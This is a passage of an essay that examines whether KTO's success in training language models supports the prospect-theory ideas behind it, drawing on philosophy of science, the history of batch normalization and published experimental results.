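\frac{P(T \mid S)}{P(\text{not } T \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid T)}{P(S \mid \text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)}
$$

Suppose someone gives a theory a 50% chance of being true and thinks the method has a 90% chance of success if the theory is true. If the method would have only a 10% chance of success if the theory were false, success raises the theory's probability to 90%. If that chance would be 80%, success raises the theory's probability only to about 53%.

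When KTO weights good and bad examples equally, nothing in its formula represents human loss aversion. The method is therefore about as likely to succeed whether people's λ is 1 or 2.25, so its success is little evidence for either value. It would have been stronger evidence if prospect theory had predicted a particular weight on bad examples and that weight had then worked best. Even then, we would need to rule out other explanations, since Tang and colleagues got their best results with double weight on failures when a program, rather than people, did the grading.

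Doubts about a theory matter most before anyone has tested the method, when the theory may be the main reason to expect it to work. Direct tests are better evidence, but they cover only the tasks people have tried. Someone who believed that bad air caused malaria might have expected perfume to prevent it as well as draining marshes did. A developer who chooses KTO for a new task because of its psychology similarly relies on the theory. Doubts also matter when a system uses the theory to interpret people's choices or to decide what outcomes are worth to them.

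### How people find ideas and why they accept them

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how someone arrives at an idea (the context of discovery) from the reasons for accepting it (the context of justification). A standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing and picturing a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it accounted for the compounds they could make from benzene. On this view, prospect theory is part of how KTO was discovered, and only the experiments can justify the method.

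Later philosophers objected to drawing the distinction so sharply. Norwood Russell Hanson argued in the 1950s that there can be good reasons for proposing a hypothesis as well as for accepting one. A well-tested account of how people value outcomes is some reason to try a similar curve in a method that learns from people's ratings, while a daydream about a snake is no reason to expect a ring. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), doubted that the distinction fits how scientists actually come to accept theories.

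Discovery can also influence justification by determining which alternatives scientists test. They usually accept a hypothesis because it does better than its rivals, but they can only test rivals that someone has thought of. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO's curve with a concave one and a straight line, natural variants for someone starting from prospect theory's value function. They did not test a reference point halfway between the average rewards for good and bad outputs, an idea Jung and colleagues arrived at later by treating training as classification.

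### Giving credit to the assumptions that did the work

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about the more general question of whether a theory's success shows that it is true. Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least roughly true, because otherwise their success would be a miracle. In 1981 Larry Laudan replied with a list of successful theories that turned out to be false, including the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid.

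Philip Kitcher, in *The Advancement of Science* (1993), and Stathis Psillos, in *Scientific Realism* (1999), argued that a theory's success supports only those of its assumptions that were needed to get the successful result. This idea is called selective confirmation.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's work on the speed of sound shows how it applies. Isaac Newton's method had assumed that air stays at the same temperature as sound passes through it, which gives about 280 meters per second at 0 °C. The measured speed is about 331. Laplace reasoned that a sound wave compresses air too quickly for the heat to escape, and the correction multiplies Newton's figure by the square root of about 1.4:

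$$
280 \times \sqrt{1.4} \approx 331
$$

Laplace believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. But his calculation of the speed of sound needs only the assumption that heat has no time to escape as the sound wave compresses the air, and it gives the same answer whatever heat is. Its success therefore supports that assumption but not the caloric theory.

### Which of KTO's assumptions did the work?

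Unlike Laplace's calculation, which relied on a claim about air, KTO relies on choices about how to build a training loss. Its curve levels off because its designers made it do so. An experiment can show that this was a good choice, but drawing a conclusion about people requires a further argument.

Some evidence suggests that the reference point contributes to KTO's performance. Fixing it at zero lowered KTO's scores in the original ablations. Newer evidence comes from diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in parallel instead of writing it one token at a time. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapted KTO to these models, using the average implied reward of the examples in each batch as the reference point. The table shows how often a language model preferred the trained model's answers to the original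 model's, with ties counted as half a win.

| β | Learning rate | No reference point | Batch average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.4% | 64.7% |

Jindal and colleagues justify the average on statistical grounds, because it keeps examples near the steep part of the curve and reduces the random variation in updates. They also prove that no other reference point shared by a whole batch adds less noise to the estimated rewards. The average plus any fixed number adds equally little, so the proof supports moving the reference point with the batch but does not determine its exact value. Raters never see this average, so its usefulness is little evidence of how people judge answers.

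The leveling-off of the curve has the strongest evidence of helping KTO, because the reasoning score collapsed when a straight line replaced the curve. This supports the principle that no single example should have unlimited influence on training. There is good independent evidence for diminishing sensitivity in people, but KTO adds little to it, because unreliable labels are enough to explain why the curve helps.

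Loss aversion resembles caloric in that it helped inspire the formula, but the formula works without it. KTO's success therefore doesn't support loss aversion. The poor scores with double weight on bad examples don't count against loss aversion in people either, because a weight that is bad for training a model can still describe how someone feels about losing $100.

The claim that KTO maximizes human utility is harder to test in this way because it is an interpretation of the whole formula, so there is no part to remove. Scores on math problems cannot test it either. We would need to measure separately how much people value the model's answers, and check whether KTO raises this measure more than methods with no such interpretation do.

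### What ablations can miss

An ablation measures what a part contributes when everything else stays in place. Suppose a method has two safeguards against collapse and scores 50 with either or both, but 10 with neither. Removing one at a time changes nothing, so each appears useless, although together they add 40 points. If the method instead needs both safeguards, removing either one lowers the score by 40 points, and adding the two results would overstate their combined contribution as 80.

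Removing part of a method to test its effect can also mislead if the developer tuned settings such as the learning rate only for the full method, because the test then compares a tuned method with an untuned one. In Jindal and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of a reference point ranged from 5.3 to 9.3 points, depending on β and the learning rate.

Critics of selective confirmation also worry that people identify the parts of a theory responsible for its success only after they know which parts survived. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford pointed out that leading scientists of the past did not regard their false assumptions as optional. James Clerk Maxwell, for example, thought light waves had to travel through a material ether, but physicists now use his equations without it. Hasok Chang made a similar objection about caloric, arguing that it played a real part in how Laplace and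 others explained the heating of compressed air. If scientists could not tell at the time which assumptions their theories' success depended on, selective confirmation offers little guidance about current theories.

A defender of KTO could make the same move by saying that loss aversion was never essential, now that equal weights have done well. There is some evidence that this isn't just hindsight, since even the paper's first draft defined a human-aware loss without requiring loss aversion. Unlike historians of physics, machine learning researchers can also remove part of a method and run the experiment again. To guard against hindsight, they can state in advance which parts they expect to matter and then test the method on new models and data, rather than choosing the essential parts from ablations that have already been published.

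### Batch normalization outlived its explanation

Batch normalization, a step that many neural networks apply between layers, is a well-known example of a method that stayed in use after the original explanation for it failed. During training, it takes each feature's values across a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Values of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

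Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015 and found that it made training much faster. They attributed the speedup to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift. Whenever training updates the early layers of a network, the inputs to the later layers change, so the later layers have to keep adjusting. Normalization was supposed to hold those inputs steady.

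Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this explanation by comparing a network without batch normalization, one with it, and one with it plus noise added to make the layers' inputs shift. The noisy network had much more shift than the network without batch normalization, but it still trained better. When they also measured shift by how much a layer's gradient changed after updates to the layers before it, batch normalization left the shift about the same or made it worse.

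Researchers have since offered several other explanations for why batch normalization works. Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that it makes the training loss change more smoothly as the network's parameters change. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggested that it helps by letting training adjust the length and direction of a layer's weights separately. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes how researchers removed batch normalization from one type of network and got similar results by changing the parameters' starting values or adding an adjustable parameter. Developers kept using batch normalization during this debate.

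The noise experiment is more informative than an ordinary ablation because it changed the supposed cause and left the method in place. A comparable test of KTO would vary raters' loss aversion. Researchers could measure λ in a large group, train separate models on ratings from the most and least loss-averse people, and find the best weights on good and bad examples for each model. If the weights represent loss aversion, the best weight on bad examples should be higher for the more loss-averse group. If they only correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples, the best weights should be the same for both groups once those numbers match.

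### Names that do the work of evidence

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticized the internal covariate shift explanation while arguing more broadly that papers often present speculation as explanation and fail to identify what produced an improvement. They also objected to misleading language and to mathematics used to impress readers. They wrote that a good paper may offer an intuition but should clearly separate it from conclusions that the evidence supports.

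*The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarizes a complaint about suggestive definitions, which are new technical terms whose everyday meaning implies things the paper has not justified. "Loss aversion" fits this description when it refers to two multipliers that are both set to 1. If the KTO paper had called them class weights, every result would be the same, but fewer readers would conclude that the method used a human bias.

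The KTO paper partly meets Lipton and Steinhardt's standards. It reports ablations and acknowledges that its value function is probably wrong for text. However, it introduces prospect theory in order "to understand why alignment methods work so well", which presents the theory as an explanation of their success. Its experiments test parts of the formula, but not whether those parts work because they reflect human psychology.

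Later papers have repeated the psychological description with less caution. In *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech*, Kotoge and Sasaki (2025) say that KTO uses a logistic value function to model loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity. But the logistic curve is symmetric, and the paper sets both weights to 1. Jindal and colleagues call the weights "loss-aversion weights" and also set both to 1 for their main results. They leave finding a principled way to choose the weights to future work. If the weights measured loss aversion, psychologists' estimates of λ would be an obvious place to start.

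*ToolRec* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes KTO's weights as modeling human loss aversion, but its own weights favor gains over losses. The system suggests follow-up requests to users of a phone assistant and learns from which suggestions they click. Clicked examples get a weight of at least 1, and unclicked examples get at most 1. An unclicked suggestion that would have activated a phone function gets zero weight, so that training doesn't make the model less likely to suggest such functions. The largest possible weight on a clicked example is 2.25, which equals Tversky and Kahneman's median λ but is applied here to gains.

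In a live test, this system had a click-through rate of 31.98%, compared with 31.67% for ordinary KTO. Luo and colleagues chose their weights for sensible commercial reasons unrelated to how people feel about losses.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also gives equal default weights, but it tells readers that they can raise the weight on bad examples "for loss aversion". Developers could follow its advice on when to choose KTO without knowing about prospect theory. It recommends the method for ratings without matched pairs, large volumes of user feedback, data with many more good examples than bad ones, and unreliable labels.

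### What psychology contributed

Psychology still helped Ethayarajh and colleagues narrow their search. There are endless possible formulas for a training loss, and researchers can test only a few. Prospect theory suggested a small family with a reference point, a curve that flattens in both directions and separate treatment of good and bad outcomes. Two of those three features were useful even when good and bad outcomes were weighted equally.

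The most valuable thing KTO took from prospect theory was probably the use of single ratings as training data. DPO's choice model compares two outputs, but a value function assigns a value to one outcome at a time, so it naturally suits data in which each output is rated on its own.

Kotoge and Sasaki's experiments show how much single ratings can matter. They trained speech models to pronounce words whose reading depends on context, such as a Japanese word that can mean "spicy" or "hard". The model got most sentences either consistently right or consistently wrong, so only 10.5% of the Japanese sentences had both a good and a bad recording. DPO could use about 1,500 pairs, while KTO could use 9,000 single recordings. The table gives the share of words pronounced correctly.

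| Method | Training data | Japanese, female voice | Japanese, male voice | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 68.3% | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Good recordings only | 67.4% | 65.4% | Not reported |
| DPO | Pairs | 70.6% | 69.3% | 68.2% |
| KTO | Pairs | 65.4% | 65.1% | 71.2% |
| KTO | Single recordings | 93.3% | 95.2% | 83.2% |

On the Japanese pairs, KTO was less accurate than DPO. It had a large advantage only when it could use the recordings that DPO had to discard. Supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 good recordings did not help, so extra data alone did not produce the gain. The gain required a method that could learn from bad recordings that had no matching good ones. Similarly, Luo and colleagues chose KTO because users of a live assistant almost never respond to two sets of suggestions for the same request.

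A skeptic can rightly reply that classification leads to single ratings just as naturally, but this is easier to say now that KTO exists. Jung and colleagues published their classification account after KTO and compared their method with it. The skeptic's claim that someone would soon have found the method anyway relies on hindsight, which is also the weakness of picking out a theory's working parts after the fact.

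Psychology also gave researchers variants to test, including unequal weights, different curves and Humanline's distorted probabilities. Some of these worked badly, which helped show which parts of the analogy to drop. If many methods from prospect theory succeeded where similar methods from other sources failed, that record would be evidence that the theory captures something relevant to training. KTO and Humanline are too few to establish such a record, particularly since researchers seldom publish the ideas that failed.

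### Checks for a method inspired by human behavior

A reader can apply the following checks to any training method that its authors justify by a fact about people.

1. Find the setting that represents the psychological claim, and look up its value in the main experiments. A loss aversion multiplier set to 1 cannot explain the results.
2. Replace the psychological terms with plain ones, such as "class weight" for "loss aversion" and "baseline" for "reference point". If the argument for the method is just as convincing, it did not depend on the psychology.
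3. See whether the value that psychologists measured in people worked better than other values. If the developers chose the value by trial and error, its success supports their tuning.
4. Look for a comparison that changes only the feature in question, with the other settings tuned again for each version. It should include at least one rival from outside the theory.
5. Check that the competing methods had the same data. A method that can use six times as many examples may win for that reason alone.
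6. Look for an experiment in which the fact about people varies and the method stays the same, such as training on ratings from people with different measured values of λ.
7. Work out what would change if the psychology were wrong. If only the introduction to the paper would need rewriting, the method's test results are what matter. If the system would misread what people want, the psychology needs its own evidence, collected from the people and decisions that the system will serve.
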